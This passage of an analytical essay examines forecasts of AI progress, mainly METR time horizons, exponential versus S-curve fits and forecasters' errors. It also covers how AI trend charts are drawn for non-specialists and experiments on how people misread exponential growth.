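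Treating either line as a forecast of capability also assumes that soon after a machine as fast as a brain becomes cheap, people will have software that uses it about as well as a brain does. This was partly right, since backpropagation dates from the 1980s and achieved far more once fast chips were available. But both men plotted the speed needed to run a mind, and training one turned out to be the more computationally demanding part. GPT-6 Astra's training took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take a machine running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed about 300,000 years.

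AI abilities also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. He expected robots with the abilities of a lizard around 2010, then of a mouse, a monkey and finally a person around 2040. Instead, AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem while they were still poor at making coffee. Kurzweil's best-known capability forecast, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, has held up better than the hardware forecast it was based on. By 2025 language models could pass five-minute versions of the test, though a bet Kurzweil made in 2002 requires much longer interviews.

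### Forecasts that were too slow

Later forecasts about mathematics, unlike Simon's, expected progress to be slower than it was. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Navier–Stokes result came 21 months after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

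Todd compared this and other forecasts with what happened. Most came from a panel that included AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have the best records on geopolitical questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
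| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the two benchmarks, most of the panel had expected even less progress than Todd. Todd attributes the low forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it was a doubling, which made 8% the natural next step.

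Some forecasts of AI progress were too high, so the claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is a little too strong. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may also prove too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having thought an eight-hour time horizon possible by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

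Forecasters also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They expected a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%. However, a model that solved every sound problem in the benchmark would have scored only about 84%, so the forecasters may not have overestimated the models' abilities.

### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend continued, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

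Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was too wide to refute the forecast by itself. Cotra gave more weight to the underlying task results, in which Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. In March, Cotra wrote that agents were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

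By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached a time horizon of roughly 40 hours, or a working week. That was the 80th percentile of the January forecast for the end of December, with three months to go. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 80 hours by the end of December, more than three times the January median and somewhat below the March guess.

The error came almost entirely from the choice of trend. METR's figures in early January supported several doubling times, depending on where the trend line started. Extrapolating from the release of Opus 4.5 with these doubling times gives very different values for the end of 2026.

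| Start of trend line | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 20 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | about 26 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | about 63 hours |

Cotra's figure of 24 hours is close to the one in the second row. The extrapolation in the third row has been the most accurate, although it drew on the fewest models and a cautious statistician would have trusted it least.

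Some forecasters accepted that the fast rate described past progress but did not expect it to last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the doubling time at 3.5 months and predicted a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reasoning training, and could not keep doing so once such training took up a large share of their total compute. Commenters thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizon, which had grown more slowly since o3. Later figures contradicted this. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, and the record reached three hours in April 2026. That is a doubling about every three months, or every three and a half to four months if METR's newer tasks would have raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by as much as they raised its 50% horizon. The forecast period has a year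 left, but the November update by Kinniment and colleagues gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which shows no slowdown yet.

### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a graph on which the 80% time horizon rises faster than exponentially and reaches tasks of several years in 2027. If, for example, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take about 21 months instead of 40. All later doublings fit into about the next five months, because the total time can't exceed 4/(1 − 0.85), or about 26.7 months.

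Cotra describes a way that an AI agent's time horizon could shoot upwards without a matching rise in ability. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If long projects consisted entirely of shorter jobs, an agent that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

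Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. The results differ a lot by quantity. The last row below comes from Todd, and a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read the time horizon off the graph.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Result |
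|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | about 4 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress on the time horizon at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the original graph. That curve contained an error, and they put progress at 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve, which was a central run of the model. A rough check supports the first figure. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after reaching three hours in April 2026, it reached four hours around June. That is 14 months after publication instead of the nine on the original curve, which gives a ratio of 0.64.

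The second verdict deserves less credit as a prediction, because readers in 2025 saw only the wrong curve. Both verdicts concern benchmark tasks, whereas Naam found a far larger gap, of more than a hundredfold, by comparing the same scenario with work inside OpenAI and Google.

Forecasting when a job will be automated from time horizons also requires deciding how long a horizon is enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved the expected date for automating software engineering at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which takes about 16 months off the time needed to get from a one-hour horizon to a working year. Kokotajlo had also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. This second change removes another six months and rests on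 judgement alone. By August the group was looking for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation, and that people disagree strongly about whether growth should be faster than exponential.

In November the same group concluded that AI progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario in one respect. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, though the low end of METR's range implied a factor of only about 1.2. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the 1.7 figure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up of that size by November a less than 4% chance. All of the group's members now expect AI to be able to replace a company's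 human researchers in 2027. They made this large revision mostly in response to one report, which suggests that the measured trends had only loosely constrained the date.

### The exponential and the S-curve

While these forecasters argued over how fast the curve was steepening, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that it had begun to flatten. They fitted METR's horizons with

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

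where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the inflection point, which came out at 6 June 2025. METR had tried an S-curve too and placed the inflection far in the future.

Much of this disagreement comes from how each side measured error. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. A 20% miss on a model with a 300-minute horizon is 60 minutes and adds 3,600 to the total, while a 20% miss on a model with a 4-minute horizon is 0.8 minutes and adds 0.64. The first miss counts more than 5,000 times as much as the second, so the newest few models determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for both models.

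The four newest models in the data did look like a slowdown. The horizon was 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025, 110 for Grok 4 in July, 137 for GPT-5 in August and 162 for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November. Plotted in minutes, these points are close to a straight line, and their doubling time is almost nine months. A fit in minutes follows them closely, while a fit in logarithms gives them the same weight as the other eleven points and puts o3 slightly ahead of the trend and Codex Max slightly behind it.

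A logarithmic scale suits these data better. Minimising squared errors in minutes makes sense if every horizon is uncertain by about the same number of minutes, but the uncertainty is closer to a constant factor. An error of half an hour is small for GPT-5 but impossible for a model with a four-minute horizon. METR reported that the exponential explained 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98), but Ge and colleagues fairly object that many rising curves would score nearly as well when horizons run from seconds to hours.

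Ge and colleagues' table of errors also shows how much the fitting procedure matters. Besides the simple S-curve, they built a model that multiplies a language model's basic ability by a bonus for reasoning, and tried several shapes for the two parts. With exponential parts, its mean squared error was 2,875, against 340 for METR's plain exponential. A more flexible exponential model should fit at least as well as a plain one, so the difference must come from fitting it to the success or failure of individual runs instead of to horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

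No choice of error measure can fix a ceiling from early data. Long before the inflection point, the 1 in the formula's denominator is negligible, and the curve is approximately

h(t) ≈ K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt).

Early in an S-curve, the ceiling K and the inflection point t₀ affect its height only through the product K·e^(−r·t₀), where r is the growth rate. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time leaves that product unchanged, so the early data fit a ceiling of three hours, six hours or six years equally well. The S-curve also separates slowly from the exponential. At height h it is lower by the fraction h/K, which is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling. Even at the inflection point, the two differ by a factor of two, which is often the uncertainty in METR's estimates for single models.

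The simple S-curve can still be tested, because it reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point. If that point was in June 2025, when horizons were a little over 100 minutes, the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Multiple of a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 290 minutes | 1.5 |
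| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 12 |

Opus 4.5 was already above the 200-minute ceiling when Ge and colleagues published. It came out five days after the newest model in their data, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from early January, gives its horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. That single estimate was too uncertain to show that the ceiling had been passed. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was enough to show it, since even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above 200 minutes.

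Ge and colleagues' two-part model gave later dates. It put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, and it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when its projected growth began to fade. On the evidence so far, growth has not faded. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Ge and colleagues could reply that they predicted a plateau only if there were no new breakthroughs, and that one must have happened. But unless someone defines a breakthrough beforehand, they could give that reply whatever the data show.

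METR's exponential extrapolation did not predict the outcome well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months, METR's headline rate at the time, would have brought that to about six and a half hours by September 2026, a sixth of what GPT-6 Astra achieved. A four-month doubling time, which METR had mentioned as a possibility based on a few recent models, would have given about 26 hours. Growth was exponential, as METR had projected, but faster than its headline rate. This finding applies to horizons measured in minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be an uneven scale of difficulty.

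### What the successful forecasts had in common

Extrapolations were most accurate when people predicted the same quantity they had measured. Moravec correctly extrapolated computing power per dollar from its past record, but the predictions about robots that he derived from it were wrong. Time horizons have also been fairly predictable, at least to within a factor of two or three over a year, but the dates forecasters derive from them for when AI research will be automated have shifted by a year or more within months.

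The length of the record mattered less for forecast accuracy than whether it described a single process. Trends starting in 2019 produced forecasts that were too slow because most of the models they covered predated reasoning training. Mixing processes can also make a forecast too fast. Extending the 3.4-month doubling time from OpenAI's *AI and compute* to September 2026 would give more than 500,000 times GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute, because that rate included a one-off jump in spending.

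The line starting in 2024 was the most accurate this time, but that is weak evidence for trusting the newest trend, because with three lines on offer one of them was likely to look good. The 2024 line also had a known cause, as reasoning models appeared that year. Knowing a cause is of limited help, though, since *METR Time Horizons* reasoned from the same one and expected a slowdown that has not yet come. Causes are more useful for judging how long a trend can continue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from compute. Companies order chips and build data centres well in advance, so forecasters can anticipate much of next year's compute. After 2030, keeping up the present growth would cost trillions of dollars.

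Forecasters cannot correct for past errors with a fixed adjustment, because the errors changed direction. Simon and Minsky predicted dates that were decades too early, while the researchers surveyed in 2024 gave dates for mathematics that were nearly three decades too late. Doubling every predicted wait, a lesson someone might have drawn from the AI winters, would have produced poor forecasts for 2026.

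Checking a forecast also requires a measure that can still rise. With scores at 94%, FrontierMath can no longer show whether next year's predictions were too low. Time horizons have no maximum, but Cotra doubted in March that METR could build enough long tasks to keep measuring them through the end of the year. METR's time-horizon estimates also change when it revises its methods. In March 2026, METR (2026) removed an unintended penalty term from its curve-fitting, two months after Cotra had forecast what those curves would show.

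## How AI trends are drawn for non-specialists

Most people see AI trends as pictures, and the same numbers can give very different impressions depending on how they are drawn. This section uses five of METR's time horizons from *Time Horizon 1.1* as an example.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
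| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

These values are from January 2026. In March, METR corrected its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but this change is small compared with the intervals.

### Illustrated timelines

A timeline puts a picture or a short description of each system at its date. Max Roser's December 2022 history of AI for Our World in Data includes one that starts with Shannon's mouse Theseus and describes what each system could do. A timeline like this doesn't require a unit of capability, and readers can understand every entry without knowing what a benchmark is.

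A timeline does not show how much its entries differ in ability. It also makes progress look faster in periods where its author includes more systems. Four of the five models in the table came out within nine months of one another, after a gap of almost two years, so a timeline of them would suggest a burst of activity in 2025. METR had also tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, and adding them would fill much of the gap.

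Roser's largest chart plots each AI system as a circle by its date and training compute. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with each gridline standing for 100 times as much compute as the one below. Google's language model PaLM (2022) used more than five million times the compute of AlexNet (2012), but sits only a little over three gridlines higher. According to the chart's title, AI systems became more powerful as training compute increased. The axes show only dates and compute, so the evidence for "more powerful" has to come from the examples in the rest of the article.

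Articles like this also go out of date. Roser published the sentence "AI systems are not yet able to produce long, coherent texts" a week after the release of ChatGPT, and a copy archived in March 2026 still contains it.

### Outputs side by side

The same article has a grid of nine AI-generated images from 2014 to 2022, which conveys the improvement more quickly than a graph would. The first image is a blurry black-and-white face. By 2017 the faces are hard to tell from photographs, and the last image shows a crowned Pomeranian on a throne, with two tiger soldiers beside it.

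But the task changes partway through the grid. The early systems could only generate faces, while the later ones drew whatever a written prompt described. Roser could not easily have used faces throughout, because by 2022 many image generators blocked them to prevent abuse. The grid therefore shows image generators becoming more versatile as well as producing better pictures. It does not show how many failed images each system produced for every good one.

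Another figure in the article shows PaLM explaining six jokes. The examples come from Google's paper introducing PaLM, and there are no answers from an earlier model to compare them with, so they show a level of ability but not a trend. In *How fast is AI improving?*, AI Digest, a website of interactive explainers, allows that comparison by showing older and newer language models' responses to the same prompts.

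Even with identical prompts, a single pair of outputs can mislead. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each try one task that takes people an hour. Sonnet has a 50% chance of success. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier GPT-5 example, o3's chance is about 65%. If the attempts are independent, Sonnet, the older model, succeeds and o3 fails about 18% of the time (0.5 × 0.35). Someone choosing an example can therefore find one that shows progress or one that shows decline.

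### Human reference lines

A line for human performance gives non-specialists something to compare an unfamiliar score with. Our World in Data sets human performance at zero and each test's first AI score at −100. The overview chart in the Stanford AI Index, an annual report, sets human performance at 100% and shows each AI score as a percentage of it.

The choice of scale can change which test AI looks closer to mastering. In the invented example from earlier, AI scores 85 on both tests, while people score 90 on test A and 95 on test B. Stanford's scale puts AI at 94% of the human level on test A and 89% on test B, so AI looks closer on test A. On Our World in Data's scale, it looked closer on test B.

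The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, also measures scores relative to people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models went from 40% below the expert baseline on biology questions in 2022 to 60% above it in 2025. The experts, mostly people with PhDs, scored 38%, so the models' score rose from about 23% to about 61%. "60% better than experts" is correct, but readers could easily mistake it for near-perfect performance, when even the best model got nearly four in ten questions wrong. The highest possible result also depends on the baseline. A perfect score would be 163% above the experts in biology but only 108% above them in chemistry, where they scored 48%.

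The eight-hour working day, or 480 minutes, is a natural reference line for charts of time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon of 320 minutes is below that line, but its uncertainty interval extends well above it. A chart without the interval would suggest that AI had not yet reached a day's work, although the data are consistent with either answer.

### Points with a fitted line

Most of the charts that Epoch AI and METR publish show each model as a point, with a line fitted through the points. This format makes the overall rate and any outliers easy to see, but it also makes the points look like direct measurements. Nguyen and Fithian note that people have compared METR's chart to Moore's law and to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Both of those describe physical quantities, while METR's chart plots time horizons, which are statistical estimates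 that change when the method does.

Readers also cannot see which models are missing. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among those without a time horizon. A gap at the right-hand edge of the chart may mean only that METR has not had time to test those models.

The height of a point on a chart also depends on the software around the model. The UK AI Security Institute drew two lines for SWE-bench, one for the best model with a basic set-up and one for the best model with the best set-up built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when a better set-up raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A chart with a single line can therefore show a jump when only the testers' tools have improved.

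The institute makes several other choices that differ from METR's. It joins the best results so far with a stepped line and does not name the models, because it wants to show general trends rather than rank companies. Leaving out the names discourages readers from treating the chart as a ranking, but it also prevents them from checking a point against other tests of the same model. The institute also says it tested later versions of some older models but plotted the results at the original models' release dates. If the later versions were better, the early points are too high and progress was faster than the chart shows.

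The error bars in the institute's chart show one standard error in each direction, which covers the true value about two-thirds of the time. METR usually gives 95% intervals, and Epoch AI often gives 90% ones. For the same data, METR's bars would be about twice as long as the institute's, so a reader comparing the two charts by eye would think the institute's results were much more certain than METR's.

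One of the institute's charts avoids the problem that capability has no natural unit. It shows how many months passed before an open-source model matched each leading closed model. The lag was about four months on one index of benchmark scores and up to eight on METR's time horizons. Measuring both gaps in months makes it possible to compare them, which could not be done with one in index points and the other in minutes. The lags may differ because developers of open-source models train more for well-known benchmarks or because their models struggle more with long tasks.

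### The same five horizons, drawn four ways

The table shows what a reader could reasonably conclude from four drawings of METR's values. Experiments have tested how people actually read such graphs.

| Vertical axis | Likely conclusion | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, in minutes | Little happened before 2025, then AI took off | No, the largest multiple came before 2025's models |
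| Logarithmic | Growth sped up in early 2025, then slowed | Not from these five points |
| Logarithmic, with intervals | Horizons grew enormously, but the newest models are hard to separate | Yes |
| Names of tasks | AI went from looking up facts to doing most of a programmer's working day | Only for some tasks, and about half the time |

On a linear graph ten centimetres tall, GPT-4 is one millimetre above the bottom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at 1.9 centimetres and Claude Opus 4.5 is at the top. More than 80% of the rise takes place in the last nine months, between Sonnet and Opus, when the time horizon grew about fivefold. The 17-fold growth between GPT-4 and Sonnet takes up less than a fifth of the graph.

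A logarithmic axis corrects this. If it starts at one minute, the five models are at 2.2, 7.1, 8.3, 9.3 and 10 centimetres. The line joining them steepens after Sonnet and then flattens. The horizon doubled every 5.7 months from GPT-4 to Sonnet, then every 1.7 months up to o3, every 4.5 months up to GPT-5 and every 6.2 months up to Opus. A reader could cite the average doubling time since Sonnet, 3.7 months, as evidence that progress is accelerating, or the rise from 1.7 to 6.2 months as evidence that it is slowing.

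A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the designer must also choose where it begins. Starting it at one second instead of one minute would leave room for the earliest language models, but it would squeeze the same five points into the top 4.6 centimetres and make the rise look gentler.

foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, uses both axes. It shows METR's chart on a linear axis first and then on a logarithmic one, where the speed-up in 2024 is easier to see. It advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point. This is good advice for a logarithmic chart. On a linear chart, a reader who followed it would see an acceleration every year, even at a constant growth rate.

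Adding the intervals removes most of the support for either account of 2025. Within METR's intervals, GPT-5's true horizon could be 150 minutes and Opus's 600, which would be a doubling every 1.8 months, or both could be 250 minutes, which would mean no growth. The ranking of the two models is somewhat more certain than this overlap suggests, because both attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise both horizons.

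The choice of axis also affects how the intervals look. On a linear axis, the bar for Opus extends 150 minutes down and 409 minutes up, and fitting it makes the graph so tall that the point for Opus drops below the middle. On a logarithmic axis, the bar is nearly symmetrical because the estimate is 1.9 times the lower end and the upper end is 2.3 times the estimate.

The growth over the whole period is much larger than the uncertainty. Even if GPT-4's time horizon was at the top of its interval and Opus's at the bottom, the horizon grew 25-fold in 32 months, doubling every seven months. In the opposite case, it grew about 450-fold, doubling every 3.7 months. Both extremes are unlikely, and METR's own fit, which uses more models, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. The five values therefore support a doubling time of roughly four to seven months on METR's tasks, but they cannot show whether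 the rate changed during 2025.

### Familiar tasks on the axis

METR's first public chart placed names of tasks, such as finding a fact on the web and training a classifier, next to the times on its vertical axis. For most readers this means much more than "60 minutes". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's technical paper on the method, gives examples that could label the five models:

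- 1 minute: look up a simple fact on Wikipedia
- 9 minutes: find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation
- 56 minutes: write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples
- 8 hours: make a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics processors

GPT-4 falls between the first two tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just above the third. The other three models fall in the wide gap between the data script and the trading tool. Because there is no label near Opus, a reader may round it up to the trading tool, which takes people one and a half times as long as Opus's estimated horizon.

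Charts can use different example tasks to label the same height. Nguyen and Fithian use looking up a fact on Google as the example of a task of about four minutes, while foxphilip uses fixing simple bugs in code for tasks of a few minutes. GPT-4 sounds more capable with the second label, because fixing bugs takes programming skill. A label also suggests that the model can do that particular task, but METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, and the named task could easily be one of those.

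Familiar units of time cause a similar problem. foxphilip extended the seven-month doubling time from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and expected AI to manage a task of one week by 2028, one month by 2029 and one year by 2031. Those dates match a 168-hour week, but METR measures working time, and the same trend would reach a working week of about 40 hours in early 2027. A "week" on the axis can therefore mean either of two horizons that differ by a factor of about four, or about 14 months of progress at that rate.

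Simplified descriptions can be wrong in the same way. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, which republishes METR's figures, describes a horizon as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", though its method section correctly describes a fitted curve. Under the curve in the earlier example, GPT-5 has a 21% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so the longest task it completes could be several times as long as its horizon.

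### Interactive charts, notes and copies

An interactive page lets readers make some of these choices. Many of Our World in Data's charts have a button that switches between a linear and a logarithmic axis. METR's page offers horizons at 50% and 80% success, the old and new sets of tasks, and the raw data. Another graph there plots every task as a point coloured by success rate, and readers can step through the models to see how each curve fits its results. This graph is the best available way to correct the idea that a model can do everything below its horizon and nothing above it. Interactive features only help readers who look past the first chart, so the default settings still matter most.

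Both organisations also publish notes, but in different places. METR prints its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the chart itself and lists dated additions and corrections further down the page. Roser cautions in an endnote to his article that the apparent speed of progress depends partly on when researchers began testing. When Our World in Data uses data from others, it adds a page on how it processed the figures. *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, for example, notes that the world figure comes directly from a Microsoft report and that averaging the countries would not reproduce it.

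Our World in Data lets anyone reuse its charts or embed them in a website because it wants to widen a discussion that it thinks is left to a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers. An embedded chart reaches many more people than the article does, but it doesn't include the article's endnotes.

News organisations often redraw charts. Schuster, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Being Simple on Complex Issues*, looked at 132 news articles about a major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Of the 47 data graphics in those articles, 34 were modified or redrawn versions of the panel's own. If news organisations treat AI charts similarly, many readers never see the version with the scale and notes the researchers chose.

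Copied charts can also become outdated. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government wanted the institute's report to "cut through hype and misinformation". The report, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling at least every eight months, and it warned readers not to treat its trends as a forecast. In 2026 the institute announced that the length was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so copies of the 2025 chart now show a rate that the institute has replaced.

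## Experiments on how people read graphs of growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people read growth, mostly using invented data or examples from savings and epidemics. Their experiments test whether readers draw the conclusions that a chart's designer expects.

### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly growing series, such as an invented pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the index should reach about 22,000. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, they reported that it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to answer with less than a tenth of the correct value. People made the same error with graphs as with lists of numbers, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

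This error is now called exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the earlier results with a simple model. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

α·e^(βb),

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, five doublings feel like one. Such a person would expect the pollution index to reach about 400. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in 18 months, but the same person would expect them to double.

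The bias also affects how people see the past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

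In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch (2011) found that most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that more biased American households borrowed more and saved less. They measured bias with survey questions about a $1,000 purchase repaid in 12 monthly instalments. If the instalments total $1,200, the interest rate is about 35% a year, not the 20% it seems to be, because the borrower owes less each month. The measure therefore partly reflects whether people notice the shrinking debt. The link to borrowing is also a correlation, because researchers cannot randomly assign bias to households.

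### Extending a curve by eye

A reader of an AI chart usually sees scattered points and must imagine where they lead. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear or exponential trends, either by pointing to a position or by giving a number. They also varied the vertical axis and how far the points scattered around the trend.

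People extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones, regardless of how they gave their answers. Their errors suggest that they may sometimes have mistaken an exponential for a quadratic curve, which also bends upwards but grows much more slowly in the long run. A logarithmic axis, a clean curve instead of scattered points, and better knowledge of mathematics reduced the error.

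Young children apparently find it much easier to see that a line bends upwards than to judge how fast it will climb. *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings* reports that first graders continued curved lines as curves 66% of the time and wrongly bent straight lines only 3% of the time, but did not distinguish quadratic curves from exponential ones.

People read exponential growth more accurately when it is presented in certain ways. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors when the same process was shown as a decreasing series instead of an increasing one, so charts of the falling price of a given AI ability might be better than charts of how much ability a dollar buys. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*,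 found less bias when they described growth by its doubling time instead of its daily rate, so METR's habit of quoting doubling times is a good one.

Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, 83% of one group and 91% of another thought other people would underestimate the number of cases, and then made the same mistake themselves.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

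A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people are good at extending. But they have to understand the axis to read a value from it.

In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a graph of the country's total COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis assigned at random. To test understanding, they first asked whether deaths had risen more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April. In the linear group 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the logarithmic group.

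The gap was even larger for a similar question about an invented infection. The published regression implies that 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. People guessing between two periods would be right about half the time, so most of the logarithmic group were not guessing. They probably took the steeper part of the line to be the larger increase. That is correct on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis the steeper part shows faster percentage growth, which can be a smaller increase in deaths.

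These questions favour the linear axis because they ask about amounts. A commenter raised this objection to Romano, Sotis and colleagues' blog post *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), and added that the logarithmic graph had no markings between 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers replied that they could not rule out that logarithmic axes would do better with other questions or a different graph.

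Participants also predicted the number of deaths one week ahead. The average prediction was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group, but the actual number was 54,256. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave a prediction within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast. More than half of the predictions in each group fell outside even the 99% range. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

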